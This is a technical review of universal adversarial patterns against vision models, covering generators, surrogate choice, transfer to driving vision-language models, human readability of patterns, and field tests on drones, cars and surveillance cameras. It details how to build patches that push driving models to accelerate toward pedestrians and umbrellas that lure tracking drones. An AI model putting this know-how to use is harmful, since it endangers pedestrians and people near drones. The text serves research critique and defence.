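With several tries, the attacker sends the outputs of different generators in order of rank, and the attack counts as successful if any of them changes the label. At a budget of 10, the average fooling rates on 5,000 validation pictures were:

| Target models | Best earlier generator, one try | NAT, one try | NAT, ten tries | NAT, 40 tries |
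|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 7 vision transformers | 18.9% | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 35.4% | 53.6% | 74.1% | 79.1% |

With one try, NAT led the best earlier method by 12.5, 6.1 and 18.2 points. In separate tests, 37 of the 40 fully trained generators beat the earlier methods, which suggests that the gain does not depend on a lucky choice of neuron. But on two standard transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, NAT's single-try rates of 18.0% and 18.1% were slightly below BIA's 19.2% and 18.8%. The last group also includes ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, so its average doesn't describe transformers alone.

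The ten-try results are harder to compare with those of earlier methods, which had only one try. A fair test would give those methods ten different generators too. To use several tries, an attacker must either see the victim's output after each one or not mind failed attempts, and an attacker who has already printed a pattern has only one try.

DenseNet-121 was used to rank the generators and is also one of the 16 convolutional test networks, but this overlap matters little. Without DenseNet-121, the averages for NAT and LTP fall to 83.5% and 70.6%, and NAT's lead grows slightly. When Nakka and Alahi ranked the generators on VGG-16 itself, the 40-try averages fell by no more than about two points.

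NAT's lead was smaller on classifiers trained to recognize bird species, aircraft and car models. NAT reduced their average accuracy from 90.8% to 40.9%, while the best earlier generator reduced it to 44.1%. On the ResNet-50 classifiers for birds and aircraft, LTP reduced accuracy by over ten points more than NAT did.

At 15 minutes per generator, the method's first stage alone takes 128 hours. If training time grows with the number of pictures, each full training takes about eight more hours, so producing the complete set of 40 takes roughly 450 hours in total. An attacker who wants only the best generator still needs about 136 hours, compared with about eight for an ordinary generator. Nakka and Alahi compared NAT only with other generators, not with a long per-image attack, so their results don't help settle the dispute with Zhao and colleagues.

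### Choosing several unlike surrogates

The second VGG network added almost nothing to GAP's transfer, which suggests choosing surrogates that differ from each other. Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for vehicle textures. They computed the gradient of the attack loss for each detector in a pool and measured the similarity of two detectors as the cosine similarity of their gradients. A value near 1 means the two gradients would change the texture in nearly the same way.

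The selection procedure starts with the two least similar detectors. It then repeatedly adds the detector whose highest similarity to any detector already chosen is lowest, until the set is complete. It chose YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet. The last two are built on vision transformers.

Dissimilar surrogate detectors pull the texture in conflicting directions. To combine their gradients, Liu and colleagues divide the texture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and, within each square, rotate and rescale the gradients to make them perpendicular and equal in length. For example, the gradients (2, 1) and (−2, 1) conflict on the first value and agree on the second, and their plain average is (0, 1). The transformation changes them to about (1.6, 1.6) and (−1.6, 1.6), which average to (0, 1.6), so the direction that helps against both detectors counts for more. Liu and colleagues also give more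 weight to the detectors that the texture currently fools least.

This method's formula does not appear to shorten steps where gradients conflict strongly, although the paper says it does. Once the gradients are at right angles, the length of their weighted sum depends on their original sizes and the weights, but no longer on how strongly they conflicted.

The texture's loss combines two aims. A detection loss lowers the scores of boxes around the car, and a feature loss flattens the detector's internal response to it. An attack succeeds if the detector's confidence in the car falls below 50%. These are the success rates in CARLA:

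| Version | The four surrogates | Unseen convolutional detectors | Unseen transformer detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| Without the feature loss | 57.9% | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Without the detection loss | 40.7% | 41.7% | 47.0% |

Without the feature loss, success falls by 13 to 15 points on unseen detectors and by 19 points on the surrogates. Liu and colleagues cite the drop on unseen detectors to present the feature loss as the part that helps transfer. But given the larger drop on the surrogates, the loss seems to make the texture stronger against both groups, with no special benefit for transfer.

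Attacks rarely work better on unseen models than on their own surrogates. The way the researchers divided the pool may explain why this one did. The procedure picks the most unusual detectors as surrogates, and the detectors left for testing are by construction more like the chosen ones. The choice also depended on the test models' gradients. An attacker facing an unknown detector would not have that information, so 80% is probably too high an estimate for that case. A stricter test would set the test detectors aside before measuring any similarity.

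Patterns trained with Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN as surrogates, which have similar designs, transferred far worse than patterns trained on mixed pairs that included YOLOv3, Swin-T or ViTDet. Transfer improved as the surrogate set grew from two detectors to four, but adding a fifth, RTMDet, helped very little because its gradients resembled those already covered. With a single surrogate, patterns trained on the transformer-based Swin-T transferred better to convolutional detectors than patterns trained on YOLOv3, which is itself convolutional. Measured gradients therefore predicted transfer better than the type of architecture did.

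Transfer to another task was much weaker. A texture trained on the detectors Swin-T and YOLOv3 lowered the average precision of the unseen detector Cascade R-CNN from 89.8 to 21.8. It hardly affected the segmentation model SAN, whose overlap with the true outline of the car fell from 84.4 to 80.4. When the researchers replaced YOLOv3 with a segmentation model, KNet, SAN's overlap fell to 63.2, while Cascade R-CNN's average precision rose to 28.8. A texture meant to defeat a whole driving system therefore needs a surrogate model for each task, and will work somewhat less well on each task than a texture trained for that task alone.

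*X-Transfer Attacks*, a 2025 paper, applies the idea of many surrogates to CLIP, a family of models that learn to match pictures with captions. Many vision-language models use a CLIP encoder to process pictures. Training a universal perturbation against dozens of encoders at once would take too much computation, so the method repeatedly selects a small group of suitable encoders from a large pool. The paper reports that the resulting perturbation fools a range of CLIP encoders and vision-language models built on them, and that it transfers better than earlier universal perturbations. But all CLIP encoders learn by a similar method, so success across them is weaker evidence of general transfer than success on detectors trained in unrelated ways.

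### Transfer between driving models

Vision-language driving models differ in their image encoders, their language models and the way they connect the two. These differences might prevent one attack from working on every car. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) tests this in the CARLA simulator with the models Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD.

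In one scenario, a car approaches a pedestrian on a crosswalk at 30 km/h, and the patch appears on a bus-shelter advertisement. The attack needs no gradients. It tries small random changes to the patch, queries the model and moves the patch in the directions that bring the model's answer closer in meaning to "accelerate". The table gives the percentage of frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action:

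| Patch made for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |
| All three | 64.3 | 69.8 | 63.5 |

The patches transfer well to new models. Fernandez and colleagues define the transfer rate as a patch's success on the new model divided by its success on the model it was trained on, and they report values from 0.73 to 0.91. The value for the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive does not follow this formula. It should be 72.1 divided by 71.7, or 1.01, but the paper gives 0.85, which is 72.1 divided by OmniDrive's 84.4. The highway scenario has the same error.

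The correction changes one of the paper's conclusions. Fernandez and colleagues rank OmniDrive as the least vulnerable to patches made for other models, with an average incoming transfer rate of 0.81, and suggest that its different image encoder partly isolates it. With the correct value, its average is 0.89, the highest of the three. Transfer is also stronger on average between LeapVAD and OmniDrive than between LeapVAD and Dolphins, the pair that the paper groups together because of their encoders. The data therefore don't support the idea that a different encoder protected OmniDrive.

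Small differences in the table mean little, because each figure comes from only about 50 frames (five drives of 8 to 12 frames each). Even if the frames were independent, a rate of 70% would have a standard error of more than six points. The table also has no row for an ordinary advertisement or a random patch, and it doesn't subtract the unsafe recommendations that the models make without any patch, so part of each figure may have nothing to do with the attack. The high rates are consistent with a shared weakness, but the test used the same simulated crosswalk for every patch, so it varied the model but not the location.

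The patch trained on LeapVAD alone matched or beat the patch trained on all three models, on every model. Similarly, Wu and colleagues' patch trained on YOLOv2 alone beat the one trained on two detectors. With joint training, however, the attacker doesn't need to guess which single surrogate will transfer well, and before these tests nothing indicated that LeapVAD would be the best choice.

The paper also undercounts the attack's queries. It reports about 6,000 per patch (150 rounds of 40 candidates), but the method scores each candidate on five randomly altered copies, which would bring the total to 30,000. An attacker can run those queries on an openly available model and then use the patch against a different one, so limiting queries to the deployed model would not prevent this kind of attack.

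## Testing whether people can read meaning in the pattern

When researchers magnify a shared pattern, they sometimes see a bird, a soccer ball or a sea lion in it. If that shape is what fools the model, a tester can use it to work out which ordinary objects might cause the same mistake. If it isn't, the tester will look for the weakness in the wrong place. Papers on these patterns make three different claims about meaning, and each needs its own test:

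| Claim | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | Viewers see something like a bird | Ask people who don't know the target label what they see, and include control patterns |
| Naming | People can tell which label the attacker chose | Have people name the label or pick it from a list, and compare the result with chance |
| Explanation | The model outputs "bird" because of the bird-like shape | Remove or replace the shape and measure how the model responds |

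People might see a bird in a pattern whose target is "bagel". They might also name the target correctly while the model responds to a fine texture they never noticed. A survey of viewers therefore cannot establish why the model responds to the pattern, which requires an experiment on the model itself.

If an attacker keeps a pattern close to a chosen picture so that it looks natural, the pattern is poorly suited to these tests. A viewer who sees a dog in it may be seeing the dog in the original picture.

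### What researchers saw in their own figures

Poursaeed and colleagues noticed a bird-like shape in the top left of an untargeted universal perturbation with an L2 budget of 2,000. They suggest that the generator produced it because a bird fools the classifier on the largest number of pictures. Their targeted patterns, for labels such as "soccer ball", "knot" and "finch", contained shapes resembling the target. The pattern for a segmentation model resembled the label map the attacker wanted. This is less surprising, because the noise in each part of the picture has to push that part towards its own label, which probably produces the map's outlines.

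Huang and colleagues looked at UPC patterns made without the limit that keeps them close to a natural picture. They write that a person can relate even these patterns to the target label, but call the meaning abstract.

All these remarks rest on the researchers' own reading of their figures, not on a test with other viewers. The researchers chose which patterns to print and knew the target before they looked, and a finch is easier to find in a mottled texture when one expects to see it.

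Magnification also affects what people can see in a pattern. Poursaeed and colleagues increased the contrast of the perturbations in their figures. Noise with a budget of 10 runs from −10 to 10, and stretching it to the full range from 0 to 255 multiplies it by nearly 13. A reader may see a soccer ball in the figure that nobody would notice in the attacked photograph. Clothing patterns have no such budget, so people can see them at full strength.

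It would be easy to check on the model whether the bird shape makes the attack work. If it does, the classifier should label many of the altered pictures as birds, and blanking out the top left corner should weaken the attack more than blanking out any other corner. Thys and colleagues had some evidence of this kind for their teddy-bear patch, because the detector itself labelled the patch as a teddy bear.

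### Whether the readable parts are the ones that work

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) compares universal perturbations with per-image noise. Both kinds were targeted and made using projected gradient descent with the same loss and the same budget, so the main difference was whether one perturbation had to work on many images.

Their main model was a ResNet-18 that sorts pictures into ten groups, such as "bird", "feline" and "truck", each made up of six ImageNet classes. The L2 budget was 6.0 for pixel values from 0 to 1, which equals 1,530 on the 0 to 255 scale. They also tested an L-infinity budget of 8 on that scale.

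The universal perturbations seemed to show dog and cat heads, birds, mushrooms and the outlines of cars, while the per-image noise showed nothing recognisable. To find out which parts influenced the model, Park and colleagues did the following:

1. They cut 64 patches of 80 by 80 pixels from random places in a universal perturbation.
2. They added each patch on its own to the test pictures and measured how often the model output the target label.
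3. They looked at the patches with the highest and lowest success rates.

With an L2 budget, some patches contain much stronger noise than others, and the model might react only to the strongest. Park and colleagues therefore scaled all patches up to the norm of the strongest one. The most successful patches were still those in which they could best recognise the target. They call this semantic locality, meaning that much of the effect comes from small regions that people can interpret.

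The test measures the model's response to each patch, but the researchers, who saw the success rates, judged readability themselves. For a blind test, they could have other people rate the patches' readability without knowing the success rates, then compare the ranking by readability with the ranking by success rate.

In another experiment, they altered the L-infinity perturbations by blanking out the least successful patches or replacing them with copies of the most successful one. The original perturbations worked better than either altered version. The unreadable regions did little alone but strengthened the attack when combined with the rest, so a tester who keeps only the bird's head will underestimate the pattern's strength.

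Another experiment compared the ordinary ResNet-18 with a robust version, which the researchers had trained on adversarial pictures. They multiplied a universal perturbation aimed at "bird" by larger and larger factors. The ordinary model output "bird" more and more often, as did a second ordinary model with different starting weights. The robust model did not respond at any strength, although a similarly trained model classified 87% of normal pictures correctly. Amplification should make a faint bird's head easier for people to see, yet it had no effect on a model that recognises most real birds. The ordinary models therefore rely on something in the pattern that the robust model does not use, and the pattern's resemblance to a bird is at most part of the explanation.

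### Why a shifted pattern still works

Park and colleagues also tested whether the perturbations' effect depends on their exact position. They made per-image noise for 256 pictures, shifted it in steps of four pixels with wraparound at the edges, and added it back to the same pictures. Once the shift exceeded eight pixels, the noise produced the target label only 10% of the time, which is chance for ten labels. Universal perturbations kept part of their effect under shifts of various sizes.

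The paper calls this spatial invariance and counts it as a human-aligned property, because people also recognise an object wherever it appears. But its own appendix gives a reason that has nothing to do with people. Let δ be a universal perturbation, x a picture and T a shift:

1. A shifted photograph T(x) is still an ordinary photograph, so δ should work on it, and the model gives T(x) + δ the target label.
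2. Suppose the model gives a picture the same label wherever its contents lie. Shifting everything back then leaves the label unchanged.
3. Shifting back turns T(x) + δ into x + T⁻¹(δ), which is the original picture with a shifted perturbation. The shifted perturbation therefore works on x.

A perturbation can pass the spatial invariance test if it works on most pictures and the model tolerates shifts. A meaningless repeating texture would therefore pass, just as a row of birds would. Spatial invariance is useful to know about when a pattern may land anywhere in the frame, but it isn't evidence that people can read the pattern.

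### Readable patterns that teach a network little

Park and colleagues used a method from Ilyas and colleagues (2019) and found that a perturbation that looks like static contains more useful information about birds than one with recognisable birds in it.

The method depends on the idea of a non-robust feature. A feature is useful if it goes along with the correct label, as feathers go along with "bird". It is non-robust if an attacker can reverse that link within the perturbation budget. To measure how much useful information the perturbations contain, the experimenter builds a training set with deliberately wrong labels:

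1. Take a picture, for example of a dog, and choose a target label at random, for example "truck".
2. Add a perturbation that makes an existing model output "truck".
3. Store the altered picture with the label "truck".
4. Train a new network on many such pictures and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

The dog says nothing about trucks, so almost everything the new network learns about trucks has to come from the perturbation. Its accuracy on real pictures then measures how much of that information is useful. Chance is 10% in each of these tests:

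| Pictures and budget | Trained on per-image noise | Trained on universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet groups, L2 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet groups, L-infinity | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

The universal perturbations contain some useful information, but far less than the per-image noise. For comparison, a ResNet-18 with fixed random internal features and only its final layer trained on correctly labelled pictures would be a very poor classifier. Park and colleagues report more than 30% accuracy for a model with fixed random features.

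The small gain over chance might come entirely from robust features, because a perturbation can slightly strengthen those too. To check this, Park and colleagues built another L-infinity training set in which the labels were rotated, so that every picture of one group received the label of the next. The robust features left in the pictures were now paired with the wrong labels. The new network still reached 19.1%, compared with 26.5% for random labels, so some useful information comes from non-robust features.

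They also changed the number of pictures used to compute each perturbation. With one picture the result is per-image noise, and with many it is a universal perturbation:

| Pictures per perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Recognisable shapes became obvious only at about 64 pictures, when most of the useful information had already gone. At 32 pictures the perturbation had little of either, so the shapes did not displace the information.

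The drop when two pictures share a perturbation is not explained by each picture getting half the budget. Park and colleagues tested this by making per-image noise with half the usual budget. A network trained on it reached 76.6%, well above the 57.1% for perturbations shared by two pictures.

Restricting the pictures to one group raised accuracy only from 23.2% to 23.9%, and restricting them to one ImageNet class raised it to 27.1%. By this measure, a perturbation computed for one category differs little from one computed for all pictures.

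### Why both findings can hold

One clear cue in a pattern, such as a beak in profile, is enough to make a person think of a bird. A network that has to classify thousands of real photographs needs many cues, because birds appear from behind, in flight or half hidden by leaves.

Per-image noise can strengthen a different set of weak cues in each picture. Across a large training set, these add up to a broad sample of what the original model associates with birds. A universal perturbation adds the same pixel values to every picture, so the optimisation probably keeps only the few cues that work against any background. The resulting pattern can be easy to recognise even if a new model trained on it would learn little about birds.

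Other observations by Park and colleagues fit this explanation. Different starting points gave perturbations that looked alike, and a penalty meant to increase variety mostly rearranged the same shapes. Adding more distinct universal perturbations to the training set barely improved the new network. The perturbations varied more when the researchers trained a model on the individual bird classes and targeted each one separately, which produced the outline of a chicken and the neck of an ostrich. These observations don't prove the explanation, because nobody measured which cues each kind of perturbation contained.

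Universal perturbations also transferred to other models less well than per-image noise did, so a pattern learned from many pictures may not always rely on features that other models share.

### The pattern as signal, the picture as noise

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that, for the network, a universal perturbation contains the dominant features and the picture behaves like noise. Most papers instead treat the perturbation as noise added to a picture.

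Their test uses the network's logits, the raw scores for all categories before the network turns them into probabilities. They record the logits for the picture alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, then compute the Pearson correlation between the logits for the sum and each of the other two sets. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

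Suppose a network with four categories gives these scores:

| Input | Dog | Cat | Sea lion | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture alone | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Perturbation alone | 1 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Both together | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

The scores for the combined image have a correlation of 0 with those for the picture and 0.98 with those for the perturbation. The perturbation almost completely determines the output, even though a person would see only the dog.

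Zhang and colleagues first checked the measure on 1,000 random pairs of ordinary photographs, adding the two photographs in each pair. In 445 pairs, the network VGG-19 gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs, and 96% of the time it was the photograph with the higher correlation. In the other 555 pairs, the network gave the sum a third label. The measure is thus a good guide to which input dominates when one clearly does, but it often can't predict the label.

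For a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion", the combined logits had a correlation close to 0 with the logits of the picture and a higher one with those of the perturbation. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated the picture, but less strongly. With per-image noise, the combined logits stayed closer to those of the picture and had little correlation with those of the noise, although the attack succeeded. Such noise works only with the picture it was made for, which fits its failure when Park and colleagues shifted it by a few pixels.

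The account also predicts that the choice of training pictures will hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet with eight target labels. Average target accuracy was 59.9% for perturbations trained on ImageNet and between 58.9% and 60.0% for those trained on three other photo collections. Plain white pictures and random noise gave worse results. If pictures acted only as noise to the perturbation, random noise should have been an adequate substitute. The perturbation evidently has to be trained to overcome the edges and textures of real photographs, whatever the photographs show.

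"Feature" here means something the network responds to, whether or not people recognise it. Zhang and colleagues saw sea-lion-like shapes in their patterns. The pattern made on VGG-16 caused that network to label 83% of pictures "sea lion", but caused ResNet-152 to do so on only 0.01%. Both networks can recognise real sea lions, so a likeness clear enough for any competent classifier to recognise should have carried over better, though the faintness of the pattern may also have contributed to the low rate.

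### Features or geometry

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had attributed universal perturbations to the shape of the decision boundary, since the shortest paths from many pictures to the boundary lie mostly in a few shared directions. Their later work links the perturbations to the boundary's curvature, according to summaries by Zhang and colleagues and by Park and colleagues.

A simplified case shows why curvature helps the attacker. A picture sits at the origin of a flat map, the boundary is one unit above it, and the attacker can move only sideways. If the boundary is a straight horizontal line, the attacker never reaches it. If it bends down around the picture, with height 1 − 0.25x² at sideways distance x, the attacker crosses it at x = 2. When the boundaries around many pictures bend in the same sideways direction, one perturbation can carry all those pictures across.

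This account explains how a single perturbation can work on so many pictures, but not why it looks like a bird. The feature account explains why unrelated pictures all get the same label in targeted attacks. It fits untargeted attacks less well, because the perturbation dominated less strongly there.

The two accounts are also compatible. If adding a pattern raises the "sea lion" score on nearly every picture, that pattern is by definition a shared direction towards the "sea lion" side of the boundary. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) combined the two ideas. Zhang and colleagues describe it as saying that universal perturbations exploit directions of high curvature to behave like features. They reply that their own explanation needs no assumption about curvature.

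The correlation test can't distinguish between the two accounts, because any perturbation that moves the output far enough will correlate strongly with the combined logits, whether one calls it a feature or a direction. Reversing the perturbation's sign would be more informative. In the simplified case, the boundary is symmetrical, so moving to x = −2 works as well as moving to x = 2. If a pattern works because it contains a feature of sea lions, its negative should not push pictures towards "sea lion". Real boundaries are unlikely to be perfectly symmetrical, so the result would show how much each account contributes rather than rule one out.

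### Asking people to guess the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to predict a machine's mistakes. In the first of eight experiments, 200 people looked at 48 pictures that an evolutionary algorithm had produced to fool the network AlexNet, which had given them labels such as "pinwheel" and "bagel". Each picture appeared with two labels, AlexNet's and one drawn at random from those of the other 47 pictures. Participants chose the label they thought the machine had given. From all eight experiments, which covered several kinds of attack, Zhou and Firestone conclude that people can anticipate the machine's answers.

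Huang and colleagues cite this work to support their remark that observers can relate UPC's patterns to the target. But the first experiment used complete images, not shared patterns on clothing, so its result does not show that people could name UPC's targets.

Choosing between two labels is also much easier than coming up with one. Someone who sees brown rings on a pale background may choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" without thinking that the picture looks like a bagel. If the alternative were "doughnut", colour and shape would help much less.

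*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* raises and tests this objection. It reports that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly between participants and between pictures. This limited agreement seemed to come from educated guesses, based on superficial features such as colour and on the few labels available. Five further experiments varied the choice of pictures, the alternative labels, the algorithm that made the pictures and the data used to train the network. Agreement fell almost to chance when these factors were controlled. Even when several networks had confidently given a picture the same label, people seldom chose it, especially if the other options shared superficial features with the picture.

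The two papers disagree mainly about how to interpret participants' choices. People can often do better than chance when the alternatives make the choice easy. This supports the claim that people and the network share superficial cues, but not the stronger claim that people see what the network sees.

A study of a shared pattern should therefore let people answer freely before it shows them a list of labels, and the list should include objects with similar colours and textures. It also needs many patterns, not just many participants. Suppose people choose from the same ten labels for each of ten patterns. If everyone recognises one pattern and guesses at the other nine, the average score is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 10% = 19%. With enough participants, that is clearly above the 10% expected by chance, even though only one pattern is readable. Reporting results for each pattern would reveal this.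 Testing scrambled versions of the same patterns would show how much people can guess from colour alone.

### Using a readable pattern to diagnose a network

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) deliberately made patterns that people could describe. Like NAP, their method searches inside a frozen image generator, but they use it mainly to find out what a classifier has learned. The attacker changes values in the generator's internal layers until the resulting patch pushes a ResNet-50 towards a chosen label, on average over many pictures, positions and transformations. The patch covers one sixteenth of the picture.

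The program minimises

L_target + λ₁L_tv + λ₂L_real + λ₃L_single − λ₄L_same.

L_target falls as the chosen label gains probability on the altered pictures, and L_tv is total variation. The other three terms disguise the patch. L_real penalises patches that a discriminator classifies as artificial. L_single is low when a classifier given only the patch assigns high probability to one label. L_same is the cross-entropy between that classifier's output and the chosen label, and subtracting it discourages patches that look like the target. The patch is disguised so that people can see which realistic features of other things can cause the mistake.

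Looking like the target class was not enough to fool the network. When Casper and colleagues pasted in ordinary photographs of the target class, shrunk to the size of a patch, the network's average confidence in that class was only 0.0024. They also printed the ten strongest of 100 disguised patches and photographed each beside nine everyday objects, and the average confidence was 0.312. The conditions differed and the ten patches were chosen for their strength, but the second figure is more than a hundred times the first. Patches could fool the network even when it did not recognise them as the target on their own. However, a classifier judged the disguise, so people might have seen a likeness that it missed.

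A patch that people can describe may still work through some hidden detail. To rule this out, Casper and colleagues used copy/paste attacks, which contain only natural photographs:

1. Choose the true class and the wrong label, for example "bee" and "fly".
2. Make several patches that push pictures of bees towards "fly", without the disguise terms.
3. Look for a feature that the patches share. Here it was coloured circles.
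4. Find a natural object with that feature, such as a traffic light, and paste a photograph of it into pictures of bees.
5. Check whether the network now outputs "fly".

In one picture, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". The traffic light had not been optimised, so it contained no hidden adversarial detail. The researchers used their reading of the pattern to predict a new mistake, which is much better evidence for an explanation than a likeness in a figure.

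The paper shows four such attacks but gives little evidence of how often the method works. For most of them, the researchers tried up to ten natural objects and showed the six pictures out of 50 in which confidence in the target class rose most. Anyone who repeats the procedure should report the results for every picture and every object tried. Pasting in unrelated objects of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from covering part of the bee.

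Casper and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept. They found that attacks designed to meet several aims at once, such as working on any picture and being disguised, were weaker, slower to make and needed more sorting to find good ones. A person still has to spot the shared feature and may overlook an unfamiliar one. They therefore point to a follow-up, *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022), which finds the natural objects automatically.

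Neither version can measure how many flaws it misses, because nobody has a full list of an ordinary network's flaws. Casper and colleagues were therefore developing a benchmark in which the flaws are known. It involves implanting trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a network give a wrong output, and measuring whether a diagnostic tool helps a person find them.

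## Testing patterns outdoors and against defences

A pattern that works on image files or in a simulator still has to work on a street, where the light changes, people move and the detector is only one part of a camera system. A tester can credit a field result to the pattern only with these controls:

- The same person or vehicle without the pattern, filmed from the same positions. Detectors also miss some ordinary people, especially distant ones.
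- The same person or vehicle with an ordinary loud pattern of similar size and colours, because a busy print can lower detection without any optimisation.
- Several cameras, distances and viewing angles, including the side view, where clothing patterns tend to be weakest.
- Complete videos, because a few chosen frames can make a failed run look successful.
- The deployed system's own confidence threshold and its tracking software, which links detections from one frame to the next.

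A tracker can keep following a person through many missed detections. Suppose it drops a person only after 30 frames without a detection, and a pattern makes the detector miss the wearer in 90% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance that any given 30 frames in a row were all misses would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Real misses come in runs because neighbouring frames look alike, so the tester has to measure the length of those runs rather than rely on the success rate per frame.

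### Umbrellas that draw drones closer

Patterned umbrellas are the best-measured of the cases that drew attention in 2026. In *FlyTrap*, a paper for the 2026 security conference NDSS, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested them on camera drones that follow a person. The pattern is meant to draw the drone close enough for someone to catch it or make it crash, rather than to hide the person.

A drone of this kind judges distance from the picture. Its tracker draws a box around the person, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box at its original size. The pattern makes the tracker shrink its box to a small part of the open umbrella, so the drone flies closer to compensate. If the umbrella is λ times as long as the person and the sides of the box shrink to a fraction r of the umbrella's, a drone that started at distance d₀ settles at

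d = λ r d₀.

With λ = 1, r = 0.5 and a start at 12 metres, the drone stops at 6 metres. The paper states that a shrink rate of 0.5 halves the distance, but its success measure defines the rate by area. A box with half the area has sides 71% as long, which would bring the drone only to 8.5 metres.

For some patterns, Xie and colleagues simulated the drone's approach during the optimisation, so that the tracker's box would keep shrinking as the drone came nearer. They tested the patterns on trackers whose weights they knew, with a person carrying the drone forwards until the box regained its original size. The patterns optimised with the simulated approach brought the drone within half a metre from all seven starting distances, while those optimised without it never did.

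The commercial drones were a test of transfer, because the researchers didn't know their software. They flew each model ten times:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

Ten flights leave wide margins. Six successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 31% and 83%.

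Only one of the umbrellas worked on these drones. Its pattern, made without the simulated approach, resembles a standing person. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten tests, and the other optimised umbrellas also failed, although one had a similar range of colours. The result therefore can't be explained by the umbrella covering the body or by its having a vivid print.

Xie and colleagues report results for ordinary photographs of a person only from digital tests, so the outdoor flights lack a control umbrella with such a photograph on it. In the digital tests against the tracker MixFormer, the photographs scored 46.3% and the pattern that later worked outdoors scored 42.0%. The flights show that a printed umbrella can draw in a commercial drone, but not that the print has to be adversarial.

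The digital tests also covered people and places that were not used to make the patterns. Averaged over four trackers, the patterns with the simulated approach scored 53.6% on familiar people in familiar places and 34.0% when both were new. The patterns generalised to some extent, but lost over a third of their effect on new people in new places.

The Tom's Hardware report *California scientists 'FlyTrap attack' on DJI drones demonstrated* states that the attack works on three commercial drones, but it omits the success rates and doesn't mention that the other umbrellas failed. It also wrongly presents the simulated-approach technique, which is part of FlyTrap, as an older rival method.

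### A shirt, a car and striped trucks

The artist Simon Weckert has designed a shirt with blurry green and pink shapes to hide people from surveillance software. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes trying it. When he held the shirt in front of himself, the box labelled "PERSON" disappeared from the screen. It came back when he took the shirt away.

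The demonstration has an unpatterned baseline, but no comparison with an ordinary shirt held in the same way. Any shirt held like that covers the torso, and Wu and colleagues' plain grey patch had already made people harder to detect. Weckert had also developed the pattern on YOLO, the software his camera was running. He says he can't claim that the shirt works on the police cameras at a Berlin underground station, because the police have not said which software they use. He plans to make a new pattern for each new version of YOLO.

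TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes a test at the Def Con security conference in August. Bill Swearingen and a video company covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose systems read licence plates. Before the video was released, Swearingen said, "We proved it was effective." The article doesn't report how many times the car passed the camera, or any results for a plain car or one with an ordinary wrap. It is also unclear whether "effective" means that the camera failed to detect the car or that it failed to read the plate.

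Swearingen says his patterns defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he has tried, after about 31 million tests. His program improves a pattern by testing it on detection software and adjusting it when the software still finds the object. If it used the same 11 algorithms for this, they are surrogates, and success on them is not evidence that the patterns transfer to other detectors. The drive past the Flock camera was a transfer test, but his own statement is the only evidence of its result.

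RFE/RL, a news organisation funded by the US government, reports that Russian forces in Ukraine have painted military vehicles with zebra stripes and, more recently, black-and-white swirls. There are no measurements of the paint's effect, but two academics told RFE/RL that it could work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy said that patterns missing from a drone's training pictures would affect its detector. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said that the stripes push a vehicle "out of distribution", meaning that it no longer looks like the examples the classifier learned from.

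Both explanations would apply to any unfamiliar paint. No report shows that anyone optimised the stripes against a model, so the trucks are closer to the loud-pattern control than to adversarial camouflage. Humphreys also said a person can easily see through the disguise, and a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology programme, said a human authorises every strike. The stripes would therefore matter most where software chooses which vehicles the operator looks at. A useful test would compare how often the same drone software flags plain and striped trucks on the same roads.

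### Once seen, a pattern can be learned

A shared pattern is the same on every object that carries it, so a defender can copy it from a photograph. The defender can paste the copy onto training pictures of people, keep the label "person" and retrain the detector. The defender can also train a separate detector to look for the pattern itself, in which case wearing the pattern makes a person easier to find.

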